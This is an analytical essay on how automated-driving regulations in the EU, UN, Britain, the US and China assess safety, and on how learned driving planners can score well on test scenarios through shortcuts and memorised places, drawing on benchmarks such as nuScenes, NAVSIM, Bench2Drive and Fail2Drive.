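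The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics is also hard to check. Its wording, that the system "shall not provide for" such weighting, suits a policy with hand-written rules, where an inspector can look for a rule that breaks the ban. A trained network has no such rule to find, and its documentation could show no violation even if the network had copied the Portland drivers' habit. That habit also falls outside the ban as worded, which covers unavoidable risks to life, not ordinary courtesy at crossings.

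The European Transport Safety Council objected that most of the tests in an earlier draft of the regulation involved only vehicles, and that the draft didn't systematically include other road users common in towns, such as wheelchair users (*Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*). The final text names wheelchair users among those the vehicle must detect and respond to. Its example list of moving objects for building scenarios includes shopping carts but still omits wheelchair users.

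### The UN framework

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two related texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement on recognising each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, that write global rules into their own law in their own way.

The central standard is that an automated driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" and must not create unreasonable risk, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. This is stricter than the EU's definition, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, since that comparison includes careless drivers.

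Neither text includes measurements of how a competent and careful driver performs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global regulation but objected that the draft lacked objective criteria for the comparison, because it neither defined the baseline nor specified how to demonstrate equivalence. Under draft guidance discussed in July, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine and apply the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the forum's papers. In practice, each manufacturer will propose its own benchmark driver, and the authority will have to judge whether that driver is careful enough around children.

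According to Sidley, the January draft also required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it "shall aim to mitigate" the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The second duty is ambiguous on a point where the German commission and the public disagree. If braking in a straight line would injure one person badly and swerving would injure two people slightly, "severity" could mean the worst injury or the total. The Alliance considered the first duty unachievable as written because sensors can be obscured and other people behave unpredictably.

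In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). That choice makes sense because a fixed test suits a headlamp better than software, which makers can train on the test and revise every few weeks. But it makes approval depend heavily on how well the authority questions the manufacturer's argument. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) discuss two ways to make such rules more concrete, which are to prescribe metrics and checklists or to define "safety" and "risk" more tightly. The UN draft set no quantitative performance requirements, so much depends on the definitions.

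In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some of its assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It is also unsettled whether animals count as "other road users". In May the group Sentient Futures proposed including them in the definition. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) notes that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question to July.

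Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, giving them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but that was wrong for Regulation 185. The global regulation has no direct legal force. Each country in the 1998 agreement decides whether to adopt all or part of it, and should notify the forum in writing if it finds that it can't.

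### Who chooses the scenarios

A manufacturer seeking EU approval knows many of the test scenarios beforehand because the regulation lists them. The manufacturer must use those that fit the vehicle's operational design domain, but may change their parameters if it documents why the vehicle is still safe. It generates its own scenarios for anything the list leaves out and describes its method to the authority.

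Publishing the test scenarios is fair to engineers, who need to know what the law demands. It also lets them tune a driving policy to those scenarios, so any unfamiliar ones have to come from the approval authority. The regulation allows for this, since the authority may test any of the performance requirements, including the one on vulnerability. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives guidance on testing for type approval.

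The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment covering cars that park themselves, gives approval authorities their clearest powers over testing. It is a step towards letting manufacturers sell such cars in unlimited numbers. It requires the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria, and lets it demand additional scenarios from within the operational design domain. In one test, the examiners place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the authority may add conditions of its own.

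The manufacturer specifies the size of the object in that test, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Read literally, this means that a system that overlooks crawling toddlers would be tested with a larger dummy. An authority could refuse that specification if it noticed the problem, particularly as the original regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks.

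Under the UN framework, authorities may also require demonstrations or additional tests, according to Sidley's account of the draft. In April 2026, the engineering society SAE proposed spelling this out, in a paper listed as ADS-20-23 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under the proposal, an assessor could ask for tests of scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions, parameter ranges or assumptions about the environment, up to the edge of the operational design domain and sometimes beyond it.

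The proposal would have let assessors probe gaps that the manufacturer had overlooked or chosen not to mention. It would not have produced a held-out test, because the assessor would have told the manufacturer which scenarios were missing, and the manufacturer would have supplied the evidence under a protocol they had agreed on. The manufacturer could have adjusted its software to the new scenarios before recording the results. To prevent this, the authority would have had to freeze the software before disclosing the scenarios, or run the tests itself without notice.

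GlobalAutoRegs doesn't report what happened to the proposal. Its summary of the last changes before the June vote covers numbering, wording, fallback requirements and data recording, but doesn't mention new powers for assessors. The subject is still open. In October the European Commission listed testing, including how to test whether a safety case is suitable, among the matters for a second phase of work. The group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. In March 2027, countries may adopt separate guidance on the current texts, which covers "confirmatory testing", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The guidance can explain the authorities' existing powers but can't impose new obligations on manufacturers.

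### Britain, the United States and China

Britain helped draft the UN rules, and its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark, "careful and competent human drivers". British authorities therefore have the same difficulty deciding what such a driver would do at a particular kerb.

The United States has no federal regulation for automated driving systems. Its vehicle standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to determine for itself whether a car complies, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case that depends on an assessor's judgement. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, asked the public about conflicts between the UN draft and existing standards. The law firm Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly" won't copy the UN text into its regulations. In July NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible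 chapters on safety cases and testing methods, and comments are open until July 2027. A bill introduced in Congress in February would expand the agency's authority and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework. For now, no federal examiner has to choose test scenarios before a robotaxi goes into service in the United States.

On 30 July 2026, China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at the UN said the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

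### What an approval claims

An EU approval rests on a narrow claim. The manufacturer affirms that the system "is free of unreasonable safety risks" to its occupants and other road users. The authority examines the evidence, carries out its checks, and accepts that the remaining risk is low enough for that type of vehicle to enter service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

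None of this amounts to a claim that the vehicle reasons about morality. The manufacturer must, however, outline the software's architecture and explain how it arrived at the system's logic, which could help an assessor understand a hand-written policy. This helps less with an *end-to-end* system, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. In October 2026, Japan told the UN working group that such systems offer limited visibility into how they make decisions, and proposed discussing whether they need separate requirements.

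An approval doesn't establish that the vehicle tracks each morally relevant factor either, because the total risk can be acceptable even when its distribution among people is not. Suppose children account for 5 per cent of the deaths a fleet is expected to cause. If a software change doubled the risk to children and cut the risk to everyone else by a little over 5 per cent, the expected number of deaths would stay the same. The fleet would still meet a target of one death per 10 million hours, and only an assessor who looked at children separately would find the change.

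## Can a policy score well without responding to the situation?

The test results in a safety case come from a finite set of scenarios, and the score depends only on what the policy did in them. Two policies that behave identically in every scenario tested get the same score, even if they behave differently elsewhere. For example, one policy might slow for children on every street, while another matches it in all 10,000 test scenarios but drives past children at full speed everywhere else. An examiner who had only the test results could not tell the two apart.

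Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one explanation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the machine-learning version underspecification.

In this general form, the argument proves too much, because it applies equally to human driving tests, and nobody worries that a new driver will run over children in towns where she wasn't examined. The second policy is also contrived, and training would be very unlikely to produce it. The practical worry is that training could easily produce a simple policy that passes the library's tests while ignoring the morally relevant factors they were meant to cover.

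### A policy that slows only at crossings

Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 scenarios contain a pedestrian, and 3,920 of those pedestrians are at a marked crossing. A policy slows at every marked crossing and ignores people. It otherwise drives acceptably, and the test deducts nothing for slowing at an empty crossing.

| Scenarios | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a marked crossing | 3,920 | Passes all |
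| Pedestrian anywhere else | 80 | Fails all |
| No pedestrian | 6,000 | Passes all |

The policy passes 9,920 scenarios, or 99.2 per cent. A second policy that responds to pedestrians wherever they are, but makes a mistake in one scenario in every hundred, scores 99.0 per cent. A developer who kept the higher-scoring policy would therefore keep the one that ignores people. Neither score would change with a library ten times the size and the same proportions, and both would be roughly the same on a random tenth held out for testing.

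The tester could expose the policy by reporting results for the 80 scenarios separately, since the policy fails all of them. The tester could also penalise needless caution by counting slowing at an empty crossing as a failure. If 1,000 of the scenarios without a pedestrian had an empty crossing, the policy's score would drop to 89.2 per cent.

A real car has failed in a similar way, though because of a design decision rather than a cue learned in training. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then switched its label for her between vehicle,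 bicycle and unknown object. With each switch it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Why training produces shortcuts

A network can use any cue that reduces its error in training, and the cue it learns may not be the one its developers had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a standard network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the two shapes also differed in where they appeared and in how many white pixels they contained. A rule based on shape, position or pixel count would have worked, and the network learned to use position.

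*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, gives a driving example. Suppose the recordings show a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can match the recordings very well by braking when the light is on, without responding to the pedestrian who made the driver brake. Once the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the cue is useless. Hiding the light from the network would produce a better policy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that extra information also made imitators worse in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

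A car's own speed can serve as a shortcut, just as the light can. If a car is already slowing down, its driver has probably seen a reason to slow, and a network can continue the braking without detecting that reason. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists reliance on the car's own motion among the shortcuts that researchers have found in learned planners, along with copying the expert's previous action and depending on the target point, a location on the route that the planner is told to head for.

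### High scores without cameras on nuScenes

The best-known evidence that such a shortcut can score well comes from nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short driving recordings, mostly from Boston and Singapore. Researchers used it for *open-loop* tests, in which the recorded scene plays on regardless of what the planner proposes. They mainly measured the distance between the proposed path and the one the human driver took over the next three seconds.

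In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received no camera or lidar data. Its inputs were the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The paths it planned had an average error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the most accurate camera-based planner in the comparison. VAD's paths led to fewer collisions, but only by two or three samples out of 4,819.

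The command contained part of the answer, because "turn left" meant that the human driver moved more than two metres to the left over the next three seconds. Even without the command, the error was only 0.35 metres. Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy" and attributed its success to a flaw in the test.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also removed the recent path. Their network, given only the car's current motion and the command, had an error of 0.35 metres. One reason for the low error is that 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead. A rule that continued straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD, a camera-based planner, when UniAD received no information about the car's own motion.

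Li and colleagues also fed VAD blank images. It could no longer detect any objects, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. They considered the damage to its planning minor, which is a fair description of the change in error but less fair of the collision rate, which rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent. When they instead halved the speed reported to VAD, the error jumped to 3.19 metres. That jump is partly to be expected, because any sensible plan depends on the car's current speed.

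The rate at which planned paths hit the kerb distinguished the planners better. It was 2.93 per cent for the network without cameras and 1.59 per cent for UniAD when it had cameras and the car's motion.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes from this work that a low open-loop error is weak evidence that a planner uses the scene. *DriveE2E* (2025) defends open-loop tests whose scenes are varied enough. The network from Zhai and colleagues had the largest error of the planners tested on the *DriveE2E* recordings. It also completed only 1 per cent of the *closed-loop* tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next.

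### Driving from memory

Newer benchmarks are designed to close this loophole. NAVSIM, for example, leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. A simple network given only the car's motion and route command scored 66.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM, while the best camera-based planners scored over 93. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) asked how well a policy could do on such tests with information about the street but not about who was on it.

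The three researchers, from Bosch and the University of Lübeck, replaced the camera images used by a planner called DrivoR. One part of DrivoR condenses the images into 64 lists of numbers, called tokens. Another part combines the tokens with the car's speed, acceleration and route command, proposes a set of paths and picks the one it rates highest.

1. They ran the recorded training drives through the image network and stored the tokens, along with the position and heading of the car at that moment.
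2. During a test, they cut off the cameras and retrieved up to ten stored memories from within 20 metres of the car, taking no more than one from each earlier drive.
3. A small additional network compressed each memory to eight tokens, using information about where it was recorded relative to the car.
4. The planner, which they had retrained to work with memories, planned a path from these tokens.

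Most of the memories came from drives several weeks before or after the one being tested. They could show the planner where the lanes and crossings were and how busy the street usually was, but not whether someone was on the crossing now.

NAVSIMv1 gives a planner one moment from a real drive, and the planner must produce a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score falls if the car causes a collision or leaves the road, and rises with progress, comfort and time to collision. The human drivers' paths score 94.8. NAVSIMv2 makes the other traffic react to the car and adds a second round of tests from artificial viewpoints near the original route.

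Bench2Drive has 220 closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator. The team also tried RealEngine and HUGSIM, two closed-loop simulators built from recordings of real streets. Every version of DrivoR in the table receives information about the car's own motion and the route command. Figures are scores out of 100, except on Bench2Drive, where they are the share of routes completed successfully.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
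|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| RealEngine, ordinary scenes | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

On NAVSIMv1, replacing a planner's camera input with memories lowered its score by only 2.6 points overall, and by 0.9 points in the 694 scenes that included a cyclist. A planner that couldn't see the cyclist scored 91.1 in those scenes, so a high score there is very weak evidence that a car responds to cyclists.

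The planner managed this partly because a human driver, who could see, had set the car's initial motion. If the driver had already begun braking for a red light, the planner received the car's falling speed and a memory of the junction ahead, and continued to brake. It also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense, and a slow car encounters few other road users in four seconds. Most of the points it lost were for progress. With a detailed map instead of memories, it scored 86.6, which suggests that the memories helped by showing how busy a street usually is as well as its layout.

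Bench2Drive removes the first advantage by starting every route with the car at a standstill. Its routes also last much longer than four seconds, so the car has more chances to meet someone. Without cameras, the success rate fell from 30.5 to 9.5 per cent. On the 30 routes that tested responses to pedestrians and cyclists, the camera version succeeded on 11 and the memory version on one. The memory version completed all five routes on which another vehicle merges from a motorway slip road, but it did this by always slowing down before the merge, much like the policy that slows at every crossing.

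The camera version of DrivoR is itself mediocre on Bench2Drive, where a planner called SimLingo succeeds on 66.8 per cent of routes. The memory version at first often failed to set off at all. The team fixed this by making it select paths for progress alone, which raised its overall driving score from 26.6 to 34.7. Because the change helped the memory version, it doesn't explain the gap.

In RealEngine's safety tests, which insert road users who weren't in the original recording, the score fell from 53.8 to 28.1. HUGSIM's closed-loop runs lasted up to 56 seconds, but the scenarios came from 12 mostly straight routes and the memory version lost only 4.2 points, so running a closed-loop test for longer isn't enough. To tell the two versions apart, a test needs road users whom the car has to respond to and could not have expected.

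Löwens and colleagues limit their conclusion to the benchmarks. They don't claim that DrivoR ignores traffic when its cameras are on, and a policy may not depend on a shortcut even when one is available. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that a camera-based model scored only 0.63 points lower on NAVSIM when it was trained without information about the car's own motion.

Other models do depend heavily on the car's motion history. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a planned path. In 120 recorded clips, removing the motion history changed the car's planned progress along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about twelve in a second set of clips with roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic and unusual driving. The cameras had much more influence on steering.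 The ratios are rough because both changes give the model inputs unlike those it normally receives. Still, they suggest that a car can use its cameras to steer while setting its speed mostly by how fast it was already going.

Camera images can also affect speed. In one simulated case in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), a model slowed for a stationary car when it had images but kept driving towards it without them.

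Testers can use the Bosch method to check a library before they use it on any car. They build a policy that cannot perceive a given factor and see what it scores. In the crossing example, a policy that ignores people scores 99.2 per cent, so a score of 99 per cent is no evidence that a car tracks pedestrians, let alone reasons about them.

### Memorised places and visible cues

In the main experiment of *Driving on Memory*, the planner took a shortcut by using the street as a cue to what a driver would probably need to do there. Its memory bank held other drives along the same streets but not the test drives, so it couldn't look up what had happened.

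Ordinary camera-based planners might still be memorising places, because both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive test them largely on streets that appear in the training data. Löwens and colleagues trained the camera version of DrivoR twice, once on all the cities in NAVSIMv2's training data and once with Pittsburgh left out, and tested both versions in Pittsburgh. The version trained without Pittsburgh scored 42.7, and the other scored 39.0. On Bench2Drive, leaving two towns out of training raised the success rate in those towns from 24.1 to 27.7 per cent. The experiment doesn't explain the increases, but DrivoR's scores should have dropped if it had relied mainly on memorised places.

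Splitting the data by location prevents a policy from scoring well by memorizing places, but not by relying on cues that usually accompany pedestrians. A camera-based planner in an unfamiliar city can still see a marked crossing and slow down without checking whether anyone is there. If most pedestrians in the new city's scenarios are also at crossings, the planner will score well.

Memorised locations have affected test scores in other tasks. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that map the lanes around a car from its sensors. More than 80 per cent of the nuScenes test samples were within five metres of a training sample. When they separated the training and test locations, some methods lost more than 45 points on the standard 100-point measure of accuracy. A tester therefore can't assume the result for DrivoR holds for other systems.

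In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) report that their planner scored 28.6 on long routes through a simulated town with that town in its training data, and 13.4 without it. Some of the drop may have come from less varied training data, because the town had supplied almost 40 per cent of the samples and the team replaced them with repeats of the remaining ones.

Their planner receives an exact list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so the researchers could move one object at a time and see how the planned path changed. The planner succeeded on 83.8 per cent of Bench2Drive's routes, but they found that it relied on shortcuts and memorisation. It steered around roadworks by reacting to the cones. It drove at the obstacle when the cones were removed, and it swerved even when the roadworks were in the opposite lane. It had also memorised the shape of a lane change, because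 the program it imitated always changed lanes along nearly the same curve. When the researchers started the car closer to the obstacle, the planner couldn't steer more sharply and planned a path into it.

In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. The planner learned to brake before the parked car had moved. Gerstenecker and colleagues think it recognised the arrangement of parked cars, which is unique to that scenario. When they placed the planner's car less than six metres from the parked car, the planner planned to drive on at 36 km/h and would have hit the parked car as it pulled out.

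Withholding scenarios from development wouldn't have exposed the reliance on cones, because a planner that reacts to cones will pass any new roadworks scenario that has cones in the right place.

### Does memorising matter on familiar roads?

A robotaxi company might reply that its cars never leave a fixed area. It can record every street there hundreds of times, so memorising those streets may seem harmless or even useful. Some evidence supports this. When Löwens and colleagues gave DrivoR memories in addition to its cameras, its success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 30.5 to 33.6 per cent. Knowing in advance where a lane ends or a bend hides a crossing should help any driver.

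But covering the roads isn't enough, because many different situations can arise on each one. Suppose ten features of a scene matter at a particular junction, such as the pedestrian's age, position, speed and direction, what is hiding her, and where the nearest vehicles are. If each can take five values, that junction alone has almost 9.8 million combinations. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty of making these cars safe to this huge range of situations combined with the rarity of the dangerous ones.

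The company could answer that a good policy doesn't need to have met every combination, because it can treat a new one like the most similar ones it has met. This is true, but it means the policy is generalising from the features of the scene, so its success would be evidence of tracking. The company would then have to show that the policy generalises correctly, instead of citing the number of streets the company has recorded.

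Before the Tempe crash, Uber had mapped the route and its test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side, while a one-day count found 66 pedestrians along that stretch. A woman wheeling a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk, was a rare combination there. More trips wouldn't by themselves have corrected the design, but the crash shows that a company can complete this many trips and still have such a flaw in its software.

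Memories of a street may even make a policy worse when something unusual happens. In RealEngine's ordinary scenes, DrivoR scored 72.3 with memories and 55.1 with neither memories nor cameras. When the testers inserted extra road users, it scored 28.1 with memories and 39.2 with neither. There were only 21 of these tests, so the reversal could be chance, but it would also be expected if memories of a clear road led the planner to keep going.

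Rare combinations also affect some people more than others. All 80 failures in the crossing example involve people away from a marked crossing, such as a child running after a ball or someone whose street has no crossing. The policy is wrong every time for these people, even though it gets 98 per cent of its pedestrian scenarios right.

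## What must be withheld for a test to be new?

Withholding scenarios isn't always enough, because a planner that relies on cones can pass roadworks scenarios it has never encountered. A tester has to decide which feature of a scene should be new, and each choice rules out a different explanation for a pass.

### Levels of withholding

| Withheld from development | Example | Explanation ruled out | Explanation left standing |
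|---|---|---|---|
| Individual recordings | One drive past a cyclist | Recalling that drive | Recalling the street from another drive |
| Places | Every street in one town | Recalling streets | Cues found in every town, such as crossing stripes |
| Object appearances | A deer steps out where a pedestrian usually does | Recognising a familiar figure | Reacting to the usual place and timing |
| Scenario classes | A lorry blocks the whole road | Repeating a manoeuvre learned for that class | A crude rule, such as stopping for anything large |
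| Combinations of factors | Development has children by day and adults at night; the test has children at night | Having met the combination | A cue that accompanies children at all hours, such as a rucksack |
| Whole factors | Development has no wheelchair users | Having learned a response to wheelchair users | Reacting to something they share with others, such as slow movement |

Withholding individual recordings is the weakest of these. If a developer splits a drive frame by frame, nearly identical images end up in both the training and test sets, because the same cyclist is in almost the same spot half a second later. Withholding the whole drive prevents this, but the training set may still include the same street from another day.

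Keeping test locations out of the training data matters more for some systems than for others. Shared locations greatly inflated the scores of some lane-mapping networks, but *BhopalMLS* (2026), which presents lidar scans for training networks to label their surroundings, found no such effect. The best network scored 71.29 on the 180 test scenes that overlapped no training scene and 71.28 on the full test. The overlapping and non-overlapping scenes came from two routes in different proportions, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden some inflation.

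Combinations are the most useful thing to withhold when testing morally relevant factors. Suppose a set of scenarios uses five kinds of pedestrian, four kinds of light and five hiding places, which makes 100 combinations. The tester withholds 20 of them, so that every kind of pedestrian, light and hiding place still appears among the other 80. The developer can then train on every kind of pedestrian, and the 20 withheld combinations test whether the car meets the novelty condition in the definition of tracking.

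Withholding a whole factor makes a good research experiment, but regulators should not require it for approval, because a company that developed a car without any data on wheelchair users would be negligent.

An outside tester doesn't control what a company's cars have already recorded. The tester can guarantee that a recording is new by making it after the company has frozen the software. At the higher levels, the tester has to rely on the company's records or invent something the software is unlikely to have encountered.

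### Fail2Drive

Researchers had usually tested driving models in the CARLA simulator on the same types of scenario they had trained them on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) instead withholds object appearances and whole scenario classes from training. It has 100 pairs of routes. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scenario or an empty road. The other adds a situation from one of 17 new classes, while the road, starting positions and traffic stay the same. Developers may not train on the routes, the scenario definitions or the new objects.

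The team ran seven learned models and one rule-based planner three times each. The table gives the percentage of routes they completed successfully.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | New routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% |
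| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact list of objects | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| Rule-based planner | Exact simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms. The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63 to 48 per cent. The two models with the highest success rates on familiar routes, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, also had the largest falls. BridgeDrive, a stronger planner, has a similar gap, succeeding on 95.0 per cent of familiar routes and 75.0 per cent of new ones, according to *AutoAgent0* (2026).

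To find out which changes lowered performance, Gerstenecker and colleagues looked at the four models that drove reliably on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They measured performance by the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either is low. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other infractions.

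| Category | Example of the change | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Roadworks appear in a lane the car isn't using | −4.4% |
| Slowing or stopping | An animal crosses instead of a person | −7.2% |
| Steering around something | An unfamiliar object blocks the lane | −33.6% |
| Behaviour | The whole road is blocked and the car must wait | −53.6% |

The design of the pairs partly explains the fall in the behaviour category. In three of its four classes, the familiar route is an empty road, so the new route is harder as well as less familiar. One of these classes puts a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road on it. All four models went from about 100 to 0, including TransFuser++, whose lidar could detect the wall.

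The steering category gives better evidence of shortcuts, because both routes in a pair have something to steer around. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to 0 when the team removed the warning sign from some roadworks. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the sign. This confirmed in closed-loop driving what the same researchers had found by editing PlanT 2.0's inputs. When they blocked the lane with unfamiliar objects, no model scored above 23.

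### Shortcuts that a new obstacle would miss

A new scenario class exposes a shortcut only if the cue behind the shortcut no longer predicts the right action. In their earlier work on PlanT 2.0, Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car a few degrees at a time in four scenes where oncoming traffic should have kept it waiting behind an obstacle. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, though traffic was still coming. The program that PlanT 2.0 imitated pulled out only when the road was clear, so in the training data a car that had already turned outwards had a clear road ahead.

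To reveal this, the test needs a combination missing from the training data, in which another vehicle appears after the car has begun to pull out. Replacing the obstacle with an unfamiliar one wouldn't be enough.

The same study found a shortcut that directly affects pedestrians. The planner receives the speed limit but not the car's speed. As the team raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner apparently used the limit to estimate the car's speed and braking distance. A car moving slowly on a fast road could therefore brake too late, even though the planner had detected the pedestrian.

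### Pedestrians, animals and rule-breakers

In one Fail2Drive class, a small group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane. The car should follow at a safe distance or overtake with enough room. SimLingo's combined score was 98.5 on the empty road and 19.7 with the pedestrians, and it collided in 87 per cent of cases. It planned to slow down, but its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The models in general tended to get too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused.

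SimLingo does respond to some hazards. Its score fell by only 9 per cent in the slowing and stopping category, which includes people and animals crossing the road. It seems to have learned to brake for someone who crosses its path, but not to keep its distance from someone walking ahead. Certifying that it "responds to pedestrians" would be wrong, even if it had passed hundreds of crossing scenarios.

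The fall from 98.5 to 19.7 can't show whether SimLingo treats people worse than vehicles, because the comparison route had nobody in the lane. A route with a slow car in the same position would have been a better comparison for that question.

In another class, an animal crosses where a pedestrian normally would. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to animals with human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, and often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. This suggests that the models recognise pedestrians partly by their upright shape, so a tester should check how they respond to a crawling toddler or someone who has fallen over. Failing to brake for a person is more serious than failing to brake for a pig, and the German commission's rules allow a car to sacrifice an animal to protect someone.

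The benchmark also replaced an emergency vehicle with an ordinary car. In standard CARLA scenarios, only emergency vehicles cross a junction when the policy's car has priority. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions. They had apparently learned to yield to emergency vehicles rather than to any vehicle about to cross their path. This behavior fails a requirement on the provisional list, that a car take at least as much care around a rule-breaker as around someone obeying the rules.

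The robustness category depends on a judgement about which features are irrelevant. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10 per cent slower in these scenarios, and Gerstenecker and colleagues count needless slowing as a fault. Counting it as a fault is reasonable when the added object is a cone in another lane. But one of the classes puts a crowd of pedestrians on the pavement, and a careful driver might slow a little beside them.

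### The rule-based planner and the limits of CARLA

The rule-based planner barely degraded, but the team had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so the scenarios weren't new to it. It also receives exact positions from the simulator, which no real car has. Its result therefore isn't evidence that hand-written rules generalise better than training.

The team uses the planner as a solvability check. If it can complete a route, a learned model's failure there can't be blamed on an impossible task. But the planner's failure wouldn't prove that a route is impossible. Its success also doesn't show that a car could complete the route with cameras alone, because a planner that receives the position of a wall doesn't have to tell a photograph of a road from a real one.

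A route may be passable even when the planner fails. In *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026), the same type of rule-based planner hit a vending machine in all 36 runs of one test. The gap beside the machine was always at least 2.32 metres wide, the car was 1.84 metres wide, and HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs. A tester who relied on the rule-based planner would have wrongly marked the whole set as impassable. Bulat and colleagues measured the gap instead, which is a better check when the question is only whether the car fits.

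They also found that CARLA runs aren't repeatable. Five runs of one scenario with the same settings produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. A tester therefore needs several runs of each scenario before attributing a difference to the withheld feature.

The driving score can also be higher for pushing through an obstacle than for waiting, which should not happen in a test of moral factors. In a corridor that two parked cars had closed or made too narrow, SimLingo never stopped, made contact every time and averaged 52.2, while models that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

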